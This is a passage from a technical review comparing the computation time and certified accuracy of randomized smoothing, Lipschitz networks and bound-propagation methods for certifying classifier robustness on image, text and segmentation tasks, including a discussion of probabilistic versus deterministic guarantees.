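At 15 seconds each, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours, but the work is easy to divide. Eight GPUs could each process an eighth of the copies and exchange only vote counts, which would cut the time per image to about two seconds. A Raspberry Pi can't split the work this way, and it takes eleven and a half minutes to compute a single certificate, even with a small network.

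Memory is rarely a problem, because a certificate needs no more of it than an ordinary prediction. The program stores one count per class and can process the noisy copies in batches of any size.

For text, the noise can be random deletions. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes a larger share of the text when the input is longer, so each pass through the base classifier takes less computation. It uses 1,000 samples to predict and 4,000 to certify.

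### Predicting without a certificate

The certificate covers the majority vote, so the deployed system has to classify many noisy copies of each input and take the vote, even when no radius is needed. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies n noisy copies and tests whether the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it abstains. At α = 0.001, a class needs at least 11 votes to pass the test, and 11 are enough only if they are unanimous. With 100 votes split between two classes, the leader needs 67.

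Prediction with the usual 100 noisy copies takes 100 times as much computation as a single pass, which is a disadvantage compared with 1-Lipschitz networks. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make abstentions more common. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can't change which class has the majority, but it may reduce that majority to barely over one half, and then 100 votes are too few to identify the leading class. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class stays ahead by a fixed amount.

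### Training with noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier can recognise noisy images. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3072, or about 13.9, nearly a hundred times the test radius of 36/255. A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to classify images with this much noise correctly.

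Lin and colleagues measured how much training with noise improves certified accuracy. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, where a certificate requires only a proven majority for the correct class. Training with noise raised this to 63.4%. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 0.4% to 56.5%. The proof applies to any classifier, but "any classifier" is misleading as practical advice because certified accuracy was so low without noise training.

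Training for randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to each training image and otherwise proceeds as usual, so a pass through the data takes about as much computation as standard training. It needs no bounds on the layers and no special loss. The main extra computation comes from training a separate network for each σ, as Cohen and colleagues did.

### What a denoiser adds

A team that wants to keep its existing classifier can put a second network, called a denoiser, in front of it to remove the noise from the image. The certificate stays valid because the two networks together count as one base classifier in the theorem. *Denoised Smoothing* trained denoisers for this purpose, but its certified accuracy fell short of Cohen and colleagues' results when the classifier's weights were unavailable.

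Carlini and colleagues used diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. Such a model already contains denoisers for many noise levels, so the program picks the level that matches σ, without further training. Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the computation grows with the number of steps, and repeating them all for every noisy copy would take far too much of it. Carlini and colleagues instead take the model's first estimate of the clean image, which requires one pass and was also more accurate than using many steps. They suggest that the later steps add new noise and invented details that can mislead the classifier.

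Each sample still goes through two networks. For ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million. On CIFAR-10, the pair processed 825 images per second on an A100, so 100,000 samples take about two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for Cohen and colleagues' much smaller network on an older GPU. At two minutes per image, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take one A100 two weeks.

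On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 samples and reported a latency of 1.5 seconds with batches of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, one certificate takes about eight minutes. Their approach saves training but makes every later certificate slower to compute, the opposite of 1-Lipschitz networks. It also works best at small radii. At radius 3, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, while the best specially trained network reached 23.4%.

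### Stopping early without weakening the guarantee

Most inputs are not close to the threshold, so a program can save many samples by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. However, it can't repeatedly check the ordinary confidence bound, because every check is another chance to be wrong. Four checks at α = 0.001 could have a total failure probability of almost 0.004.

Horváth and colleagues solve this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides α equally among the checks. Their procedure has four stages, which draw 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 new samples, each with a failure probability of α/4. After each stage, it certifies the target radius, gives up if success looks very unlikely, or continues. The last stage is 20% larger than usual to make up for the stricter test. The guarantee is as strong as before, but the user has to choose the radius in advance instead of getting it from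 the procedure.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25, the first stage settled 75% of inputs, and only 3% reached the last. The average number of samples fell by a factor of 20. The 3% that reached the last stage were borderline images, and they account for about three quarters of the samples still drawn. With a base classifier trained to give more consistent answers under noise, the reduction rose to a factor of 34.

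At radius 0.75, it was only about 6. That radius is 3σ, and certifying it at the stricter failure probability takes over 6,000 unanimous votes, so the first two stages can only reject inputs.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses sequential tests that remain valid after every vote. One works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if the candidate's true share were equal to the threshold. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler reaches 1,000 coins by betting on the candidate, the program can conclude that the share is above the threshold, with a failure probability of 0.001.

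Being able to stop at any time requires a few extra votes. At radius 36/255 with σ = 0.25, the betting test needs 28 unanimous votes, whereas a single test at a fixed sample size needs 21. But the betting test avoids the big jumps between stages. On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 531 samples at radius 0.5 and 2,130 at radius 2, compared with 1,976 and 4,623 for Horváth and colleagues' staged method. It took 0.05 seconds per image at the smaller radius and 0.17 seconds at the larger one.

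These savings mostly disappear if the user wants a precise radius. Voráček also ran the test until the interval around the vote share was at most 0.01 wide, which took about 200,000 samples per image. Sequential tests are the best choice for checking whether a prediction can be certified at one given radius.

Voráček's other improvement needs no extra samples. The ordinary confidence bound is looser than necessary when the votes are unanimous, because its actual failure probability is below α. Mixing one random number into the calculation raises that probability to exactly α. With 100 unanimous votes, a typical draw raises the largest radius from 1.50σ to 1.55σ.

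### Replacing the samples with a model

Other methods avoid most of the noisy forward passes. *RRISE* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that only reduce the number of samples or reuse information from related classifiers. The savings can be larger, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

One such method, Accelerated Smoothing, trains a second network to predict the vote counts. Lin and colleagues report that it takes 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, after up to 190 hours spent generating training targets. It has no formal guarantee, because nothing limits the error in a predicted count.

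Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, calculates how noise should affect the class scores. It runs the network once on the clean image and approximates everything before the last layer by a linear function. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise on the image produces roughly Gaussian noise on the scores. The method converts the resulting score distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it. This takes very little computation because the draws don't involve the network. The rest of the procedure is as before.

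The paper describes the saving as nearly an order of magnitude. The measured saving on an A100 is slightly larger, with times falling from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi, the time for one certificate fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

There is good reason to doubt that the result is a formal certificate, as Lin and colleagues present it. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The paper proves that the conversion to a Dirichlet distribution is accurate when the scores vary little, but it doesn't subtract the remaining error from the radius. The proof also leaves out the error from the linear approximation. That approximation is meant for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about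 28.

For a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images, the paper reports a certified accuracy at radius zero of 85.4% with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing and 8.4% with ordinary smoothing. Ordinary smoothing counts 100,000 real votes, so its estimates of the vote shares are very precise. For at least 77% of the test images, the new method therefore certifies a majority for the correct class that the count of real votes could not confirm. Its radii are better understood as quick estimates than as certificates for the smoothed network.

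Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a faster test, such as whether the base classifier's top score on one noisy copy of the input is above a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled calibration images, so that an input whose prediction an attacker has changed rarely passes the test.

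Because the test uses a noisy copy, the Lipschitz property of smoothing also limits how much a small perturbation can raise the probability of a false approval. In the simplest version, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, limiting the false approval rate to about 2.7% on clean calibration images is enough to guarantee a rate of at most 5% under attack.

On ImageNet, ProxC approved 56% of inputs with 51 forward passes each, 50 for the prediction and one for the test. Smoothing with 2,000 passes certified 70%. Running the full certificate on every input that ProxC rejected brought the total approved or certified to 72%, but the average rose to 829 passes per input, only 2.4 times fewer than smoothing alone. The 5% limit is an average over future inputs and calibration sets, not a guarantee for any particular image. It also requires the clean images in deployment to resemble those in the calibration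 set, which ordinary smoothing doesn't.

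## What direct comparisons of cost and certified accuracy show

The table lists the forward-pass equivalents for the running example, a network with 1,000 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units each and 10 classes.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin | 1 | Weights prepared in advance |
| Interval bounds | 2 | One fixed radius |
| CROWN-IBP | 11 | One fixed radius |
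| Interval bounds with a search | 14 | Radius found to within 0.01 |
| Full CROWN, few undecided ReLUs | 70 | 3% of units undecided |
| Smoothing, easy input, radius 36/255 | 121 | Unanimous votes, σ = 0.25 |
| Smoothing, easy input, radius 1 | 401 | Unanimous votes, σ = 0.5 |
| Full CROWN | 2,000 | One fixed radius |
| Smoothing, usual procedure | 100,100 | Returns a radius |
| Branch and bound | No fixed number | Depends on the input |

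The ratios leave out each network's size and accuracy, how tight its certificates are, and how much of the work can run in parallel. Only experiments that measure both time and certified accuracy can show how much these omissions matter.

### Four methods on one architecture

In 2021, Leino and colleagues timed four methods on the CIFAR-10 test set, using the same eight-layer architecture for each. Their own network, GloRo, uses a global Lipschitz bound, and BCP uses local bounds. KW, from 2018, solves a relaxed optimisation problem for every image. They measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

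| Method | Time for 10,000 images | Memory per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 0.4 s | 1.8 MB | 58.4% |
| BCP | 5.8 s | 19.1 MB | 51.3% |
| KW | 2,516 s | 1,438 MB | 50.9% |
| Smoothing | 36,846 s | 19.8 MB | 64.2% |

KW took more than 6,000 times as long as GloRo and used about 800 times as much memory. Smoothing took more than ten hours, about 92,000 times as long as GloRo. This ratio is close to the 100,000 passes in the usual smoothing procedure, so the forward-pass equivalent is a good estimate of running time when the networks have the same architecture and the GPU is busy throughout.

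The smaller differences are less reliable. KW ran on a Titan RTX GPU instead of an RTX 3080. GloRo ran in TensorFlow, while KW and BCP ran in PyTorch. Leino and colleagues left PyTorch's gradient tracking on, although certification doesn't need it, because they couldn't turn it off in TensorFlow. GloRo's time also depends on the activation function. With ReLUs instead of pair-sorting, it took 0.2 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell to 51.0%.

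Smoothing certified more images than GloRo in only two of the four settings reported by Leino and colleagues, although they write that it typically certifies more. Smoothing led on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST at radius 0.3 (97.4% compared with 95.7%). GloRo led on MNIST at radius 1.58 (62.8% compared with 59.1%) and on Tiny ImageNet (22.4% compared with 16.9%). Using one small architecture for every method makes the timings comparable but prevents smoothing from using a very large base classifier.

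The accuracies are now out of date. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters and generated training images, reaches 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. The gap in the number of passes has not changed since 2021, unless the user stops sampling early.

### When the input is text

The computation a method needs can change greatly with the type of perturbation. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much a single edit can change the class scores of a small convolutional network. Dividing the margin by that bound and rounding down gives the number of edits the prediction can withstand.

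Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared this Lipschitz method, LipsLev, with interval bounds and with brute force, which runs the network on every possible edited text. The table gives the certified accuracy for one edit and the average time per text on an A100 GPU. They trained three versions of the network for each dataset, and the table shows results for the one on which LipsLev did best.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Brute force | Interval bounds | LipsLev |
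|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1%, 29 s | 29.1%, 32 s | 38.8%, 0.010 s |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2%, 2.3 s | 19.0%, 3.0 s | 18.7%, 0.002 s |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0%, 979 s | 91.3%, 990 s | 91.3%, 0.014 s |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4%, 130 s | 61.5%, 138 s | 31.4%, 0.005 s |

For these text edits, interval bounds were slightly slower than brute force, which checks every edited text and gives the exact answer, so there is no reason to use them for this problem. On an image, interval bounds take only two passes through the network. But they need an input of fixed length, and an insertion or deletion changes the length of the text. Even for replacements alone, intervals wide enough to allow any character at any position would include every text of that length. The program therefore has to run the first layers on each edited text separately and can use intervals only after that. One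 sentence in SST-2 can have up to 33,742 edited versions, and one text in AG-News up to 85,686.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe LipsLev as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives, but their own runtimes show that it is about 900 to 165,000 times faster, or three to five orders of magnitude. The advantage grows with the number of edits, because two edits can produce billions of versions of a long text. Brute force ran out of time at two edits, while LipsLev still needed one pass and certified 13.9% of the AG-News texts and 75.3% of the Fake-News texts.

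For one edit to a short sentence, though, brute force may be the better choice. On SST-2 it took about two seconds and certified more than twice as many sentences as LipsLev. It also works on any network, while LipsLev needs one with a small Lipschitz constant. Networks constrained this way were 63% to 67% accurate on held-out SST-2 sentences, compared with 86% to 89% for ordinarily trained networks. Always predicting the more common label would be about 56% accurate.

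### Segmentation with a network built for each method

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares a Lipschitz network with SegCertify, a 2021 smoothing method for segmentation. The comparison uses certified pixel accuracy, a guaranteed minimum for the share of pixels that the network classifies correctly under any perturbation of a given ℓ2 size.

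A Lipschitz constant limits the change in the network's whole output, so an attacker has to divide a fixed budget among the pixels. Suppose four correctly classified pixels have certified radii of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.20, and the perturbation has size 0.1. Any one of the first three pixels might become misclassified on its own. But the squares of their radii add up to 0.0149, which exceeds the budget of 0.1² = 0.01, so at most two of them can become misclassified at once. To find the worst case for a whole image, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares, starting with the smallest and stopping before the total exceeds the budget. This takes very little time compared with the forward pass.

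SegCertify instead produces a list of pixels that can't change. In the example, only the pixel with radius 0.20 would be on that list, so the certified pixel accuracy would be 25%, compared with 50% under the shared budget. Both numbers are valid lower bounds on the same quantity, but the shared budget gives the Lipschitz method an advantage unrelated to its network. The shared budget is also less informative, because it limits the number of pixels that can change but doesn't identify them.

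In the main comparison, each method had its own network based on the DeepLabV3 segmentation design. The comparison used 1,024 × 1,024 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and ran on an A100. Massena and colleagues trained SegCertify's network on noisy images and chose the best noise level for each test.

| Radius | Method | Passes | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
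| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

SegCertify was worse with 60 passes and better with 80 or 120. The results change so much between 60 and 80 passes because SegCertify's 99.9% confidence level has to hold for a million pixels at once. For the first pixel to pass its test, the allowed failure probability is 0.001 divided by the number of pixels, or about one in a billion. At σ = 0.2 and radius 0.1, that takes 57 unanimous votes, compared with 19 for a single prediction. With 60 passes, even a few dissenting votes would rule a pixel out. More noise lowers the number of votes required, which is probably why σ = 0.3 worked better with 60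 passes, but it also makes the image harder to segment.

Massena and colleagues conclude that smoothing needs about 600 times as long to match the Lipschitz network. The forward passes take only a small part of that time. At radius 0.17, going from 60 to 120 passes added three seconds, or 0.05 seconds per pass, so all 120 should take about six seconds. The remaining 57 seconds or so probably go mainly to the statistical test for each pixel. Most of that work looks avoidable, because 120 votes can give only 121 different counts for a pixel. The program could calculate the result for each count once and look it up. Smoothing would then take closer to 60 times as long as the Lipschitz network, which is still too slow for live video.

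Pixel accuracy also makes the guarantee look stronger than it is for small objects. Roads and buildings fill most of a street scene, so a network can classify most pixels correctly while misclassifying nearly all the pixels that show people. Intersection over union, a standard measure for a single class, divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class by the number that belong to it, are assigned to it, or both. For people in the street scenes, the Lipschitz network scored 47.4% without a perturbation. Its guaranteed minimum was 31.8% at radius 0.01 and 3.8% at radius 0.1, where certified pixel accuracy was 81.8%.

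### Both methods on the same network

Massena and colleagues also ran SegCertify on the Lipschitz network itself, using 128 × 128 photographs of cats and dogs and a radius of 0.1. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples before it certified more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, and took roughly 2,000 times as long.

This experiment holds the network fixed, so it shows how much each certificate can prove about the same predictions. Few people have to choose between certificates for a fixed network in practice, because anyone who has a Lipschitz network can already get its certificate with almost no extra computation. The results on street scenes are more relevant to someone deciding what to build, who can train a different network for each method.

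The comparison on a shared network helps explain why smoothing won on the street scenes. If smoothing's bound were much tighter, smoothing should also have won on the shared network with few samples. It didn't, so its advantage at 80 and 120 passes probably comes from a better base network. When Massena and colleagues trained both kinds of network purely for accuracy on the street scenes, the unconstrained one classified 94.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 92.1% for the Lipschitz one. The average intersection over union, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, was 64.6% for the unconstrained network and 51.8% for the Lipschitz one. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different images and failure probabilities.

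A comparison on one network also depends on what that network was trained for. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) used a small CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, trained on noisy images, which suits smoothing. At radius 0.14, smoothing with 10,000 samples certified 47.9% of images, compared with 40.0% for the Lipschitz bound. At radius 0.42, the Lipschitz bound certified more, 13.7% compared with 6.4%. They used a simpler radius formula for smoothing than the usual one, which may have lowered smoothing's results.

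In that experiment, smoothing took 0.9 seconds per image and the Lipschitz certificate took 0.004 seconds. Smoothing took only 225 times as long despite making 10,000 times as many passes, because a single image leaves most of a GPU idle and the first few hundred noisy copies add little time. Leino and colleagues ran both methods on large batches of images, and the ratio of their times was close to the ratio of passes. Smoothing is therefore less of a slowdown for a user waiting for one answer than for a server with a queue of images.

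Delattre and colleagues also combined the two guarantees. Averaging over noise makes a function less steep, so if the network has a known Lipschitz constant, the averaged function has a smaller constant than either the noise or the network could guarantee alone. At the best noise level, the combined constant is 21% smaller, which makes the radius about 26% larger. Certified accuracy rose to 52.6% at radius 0.14 and 21.9% at radius 0.42. The combination takes as many passes as ordinary smoothing, so it suits someone who has already decided to use sampling.

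### ImageNet at equal radius

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, and the one-billion-parameter version certifies 21.1%. Both results are for all 1,000 classes, unlike the 30.0% that Hu and colleagues report for the easier 400-class subset.

Delattre and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 53.9% for smoothing at radius 1, with 10,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001. They started from the diffusion denoiser and vision transformer that Carlini and colleagues had used, which certified 51.6% in the same test. The improvement comes from replacing votes with graded scores. Each noisy copy of the input contributes a score for every class, and if the scores vary little between copies, a statistical bound that accounts for this gives a larger radius.

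The gap of 31 points is too large to be sampling error, since even a test on 1,000 images would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The choice of radius doesn't explain it either. Smoothing certifies 27.4% at radius 2, more than LipNeXt does at radius 1. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for the much smaller radius of 36/255, and it reached 41.2%, still less than smoothing certifies at radius 1.

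Part of the gap may come from training data. LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet, while smoothing can use public models that other groups may have trained on much larger datasets. This makes the comparison less useful for judging the mathematics of the two certificates, but it is still useful to a company choosing a method, which could use the same public models. Hu and colleagues suggest training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images, which would test how much the training data matters.

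The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained with generated images, reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (about 0.42). Smoothing reaches 60.2% at the larger radius of 0.5, so it leads by at least 4.4 points at 0.42. LipNeXt is more accurate on unperturbed images, at 92.7% compared with 88.5%, because it doesn't have to classify noisy images. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and Lipschitz networks have so far lost more accuracy than smoothing on tasks with many classes.

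Multiplying each network's parameter count by its number of passes gives a rough comparison of the computation needed for one ImageNet certificate. This assumes that all the networks use each weight the same number of times per image. The denoiser and classifier used by Carlini and colleagues have 857 million parameters in total and run 10,000 times, which gives 8.57 trillion. That is about 8,000 times the figure for a single pass through the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 4,000 times the figure for the larger LipNeXt. The true ratios are probably higher, because a denoiser that works at full resolution applies its weights at more positions.

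Stopping early would greatly reduce the ratio. An image whose noisy copies all get the same label needs only 401 passes at σ = 0.5, or about 160 times the computation of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. More passes through LipNeXt, however, can't raise its certified accuracy.

The operation count is a safer guide to cost than measured times, which are harder to compare. Delattre and colleagues report about seven seconds per image on a V100, an older data-centre GPU, for both 10,000 ImageNet samples and 100,000 CIFAR-10 samples. At the speed Carlini and colleagues measured on a newer A100, 100,000 CIFAR-10 samples would take two minutes. The seven-second times may cover only part of the procedure or rely on several GPUs.

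### Including the cost of training

For a team that has to train its own network, the total is

total cost = training cost + number of certificates × cost per certificate.

A method that takes longer to train but certifies inputs faster saves time overall once it has certified enough inputs. The break-even number of inputs is the extra training time divided by the time saved per certificate.

Suppose a Lipschitz network takes 24 hours to train and the base classifier for smoothing takes two. If each smoothing certificate takes 15 seconds and a Lipschitz certificate takes almost no time, the 22 extra hours of training would be enough to certify about 5,300 images with smoothing, just over half of the CIFAR-10 test set. These numbers are only illustrative, because the training times are two of the budgets from the benchmark of 1-Lipschitz layers and the 15 seconds come from a different network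 on a 2019 GPU.

The measurements by Leino and colleagues allow a more consistent calculation. GloRo took about 89 minutes longer to train than an ordinary network. They assume that adding noise to the training images for smoothing has a negligible effect on training time. Smoothing took 3.7 seconds per certificate, so certifying about 1,440 images would take as long as GloRo's extra training.

Early stopping makes the break-even point much higher. Voráček's betting test averaged 0.05 seconds per image when checking a CIFAR-10 prediction at radius 0.5, so the 22 extra hours are enough time for about 1.6 million certificates. But the total should also include the many passes the smoothed classifier needs for every prediction it makes without a certificate.

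The extra time needed to train Lipschitz networks is also shrinking. With a batch of 30 images, Massena and colleagues found that their Lipschitz network took 2.36 times as long per training step as an unconstrained one. With a batch of 100, it took only 1.09 times as long. They attribute this to the weights being prepared once per batch, whatever its size. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed amount of extra work would have added the same time per step at both batch sizes, and the measured differences were about 0.11 seconds with 30 images and 0.02 seconds with 100.

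The break-even formula assumes that the certificates are equally useful. On ImageNet at radius 1, a team that chose LipNeXt to save computation would certify fewer than half as many images as it would with smoothing. The formula also assumes that smoothing requires training. If suitable public models exist, smoothing can skip training, and the Lipschitz network then has to save enough time during certification to offset its entire training time.

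### Which costs matter for which use

**Auditing a test set.** An audit happens once per model, so slow methods are practical. With the denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues, one A100 would need two weeks for the full CIFAR-10 test set, but only 17 hours for a random sample of 500 images, which gives a standard error of at most 2.2 points. The main consideration is how much a method can prove about the model the team intends to use.

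**Certifying every live prediction.** For a camera that records 30 frames per second, or about 2.6 million a day, smoothing would keep 450 GPUs busy at 15 seconds per certificate. At Voráček's average of 0.05 seconds, it would need only one or two, but borderline frames would take much longer than average, and a control system can't wait for them. Lipschitz margins and interval bounds are fast and take a predictable time for every frame. But the Lipschitz segmentation network needs about 0.1 seconds for a large street scene on an A100, so it could process only about ten frames per second one at a time.

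A certificate can be fast to compute but too weak to act on. Massena and colleagues also trained a Lipschitz network to mark polyps, small growths in the bowel, in endoscopy images. A forward pass took about 0.05 seconds, but at radius 0.1 they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

Leino and colleagues suggest using slower methods as a fallback when the global bound fails. Branch and bound suits this role well because it certifies the same network and could run later on the frames that matter most. Smoothing is a less natural fallback because its certificate covers the majority vote, which may differ from the prediction the system has already made.

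If an existing network can't be retrained, the choice of method depends mainly on the network's size. Branch and bound can often determine exactly whether a network with a few hundred units, such as an aircraft controller, is robust. For a large image classifier with ordinary training, the practical option is randomized smoothing with a denoiser. The team then has to deploy the denoiser and the vote along with the classifier, because the classifier alone remains uncertified.

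## Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

A randomized smoothing certificate can be false because of an unlucky sample. Certificates from Lipschitz margins and bound propagation don't depend on sampling, so mathematically they have no chance of being false. How much this difference matters depends on what each certificate covers and how many certificates a system issues.

### What each certificate covers

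A Lipschitz margin certificate with radius R guarantees that the deployed network makes the same prediction for every input within R of the given input. A bound propagation certificate guarantees the same for every input in the region the user chose. If the Lipschitz constant is a valid bound and the arithmetic is exact, both kinds of certificate are always correct, and repeating the calculation gives the same result.

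Smoothing certificates apply to an ideal smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier would choose most often over all possible noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random sample, the certification procedure either abstains or returns a class that the ideal classifier predicts everywhere within the returned radius. The guarantee is probabilistic only because the procedure estimates the class probabilities from that sample. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the guarantee would be deterministic over the whole ball if these probabilities were known.

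Each vote must also be independent of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a base classifier that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. An early certificate would rest on 100,000 unanimous votes for class 0, but the classifier would later assign the same input to class 1.

### What the failure probability measures

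The failure probability α limits the chance that sampling gives too high a lower bound on the vote share, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the bound is valid, no perturbation within the radius changes the ideal vote, however many the attacker tries. A bound that is too high makes the radius larger than the proof supports, but there may still be no successful attack within it, because the radius formula assumes the worst possible base classifier.

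When the procedure returns too large a radius, the excess is usually tiny. With σ = 0.25 and a true vote share of 90%, 100,000 votes typically give a radius of about 0.316. The bound on the share is too high in one case in a thousand, and the radius then exceeds the one that the true share supports by about 0.0004 on average.

The value α limits only how often the procedure goes wrong over many repetitions. It is not the probability that a particular certificate is false. Voráček points out that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once it has been computed.

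The share of issued certificates that are false can also be higher than α. Suppose a team tests 10,000 images at one fixed radius, and only 100 have a high enough vote share. At α = 0.001, the other 9,900 could produce up to 9.9 false certificates on average. If all 100 qualifying images pass, about 9% of the issued certificates could be false. But reaching 9% would require all 9,900 other images to be just below the threshold. At radius 1 with σ = 0.5, the threshold is a vote share of 97.7%. An image with a share of 95% has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of winning the 301 unanimous votes needed for a certificate.

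### The ideal vote and the vote that actually runs

The base classifier may disagree with the certified prediction even on the unperturbed input. The construction in Cohen and colleagues' tightness proof shows this. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the base classifier predicts "dog" between −0.5 and 0.5 and "cat" everywhere else. With σ = 1, adding noise to the input 0 gives a number in the dog interval 38% of the time, so the base classifier predicts "cat" for the other 62%. For any other input, the noisy value falls in the dog interval even less often. The ideal smoothed classifier therefore predicts "cat" everywhere, and smoothing certifies "cat" at 0 with a radius of about 0.30, although the base classifier predicts "dog" there. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also identifies the smoothed classifier as the certified model.

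The deployed program can't run the ideal classifier, so it takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input. If it draws enough copies to certify each input as it arrives, the same votes give both the class and the radius, and a single failure probability α covers both. Often, a team certifies a test set in advance and uses a smaller vote for live predictions, which has its own failure probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that their prediction procedure returns a class other than the ideal classifier's with probability at most α. When a certified image arrives with a perturbation within its certified radius, the program therefore returns the certified class or abstains, except with probability at most 2α.

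The program can abstain, which weakens this guarantee considerably. Suppose the lower bound on cat's share is 89.7%, which gives the radius of 0.316 at σ = 0.25. In the worst case, a perturbation of size 0.30 reduces the share to 52.6%. With 100 votes, the program would abstain more than 99% of the time. The certificate would still be true, but the user would have no prediction. At a share of 75%, 100 votes give an answer about 97% of the time, but the radius within which the share is certified to stay above 75% is only 0.148.

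Abstentions do less harm on ordinary images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 removed nearly all the abstentions but raised accuracy only from 65% to 69%, because the procedure then misclassified most of the images it had abstained on. At both sample sizes, the share of predictions that differed from a vote of 100,000 copies rounded to zero. When a deterministic certifier fails to certify an input, its network still makes a prediction.

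### Ten thousand certificates

At α = 0.001, a set of 10,000 certificates contains at most 10 false ones on average. These errors barely affect reported certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that converts the measured figure into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy on the test set. If the measured figure is 49%, the true one is, with 99.9% confidence, at least 48.0% for 500 images and at least 48.8% for 10,000.

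A stronger claim is that all 10,000 certificates are true. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so setting α to one in ten million makes this claim hold with a probability of at least 99.9%. The number of unanimous votes needed is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α, so lowering α from 0.001 to one in ten million increases it by a factor of only 7/3. At radius 1 with σ = 0.5, it rises from 301 to 701.

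A team that draws 100,000 copies can keep the same number and accept slightly smaller radii. For the image with 90% of the votes, the radius falls from 0.316 to 0.313. The largest possible radius, for a unanimous vote, falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

### Reusing the same noise

A program can draw 100,000 noise patterns once and add the same ones to every image. For CIFAR-10 images, the patterns take up about 1.2 GB at four bytes per value. Each certificate still has a failure probability of at most α, provided nobody chose the image with knowledge of the noise. The expected number of false certificates also stays at 10 or fewer in 10,000, because expected values add even when the failures are not independent.

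Sharing noise across images changes how failures cluster, but not their average number. If each of 10,000 certificates has a failure probability of exactly 0.001, an average of 10 are false. With fresh noise for each image, the failures are independent, so at least one false certificate is almost certain. With shared noise, in an extreme case, all 10,000 certificates could be false together with probability 0.001 and all true otherwise.

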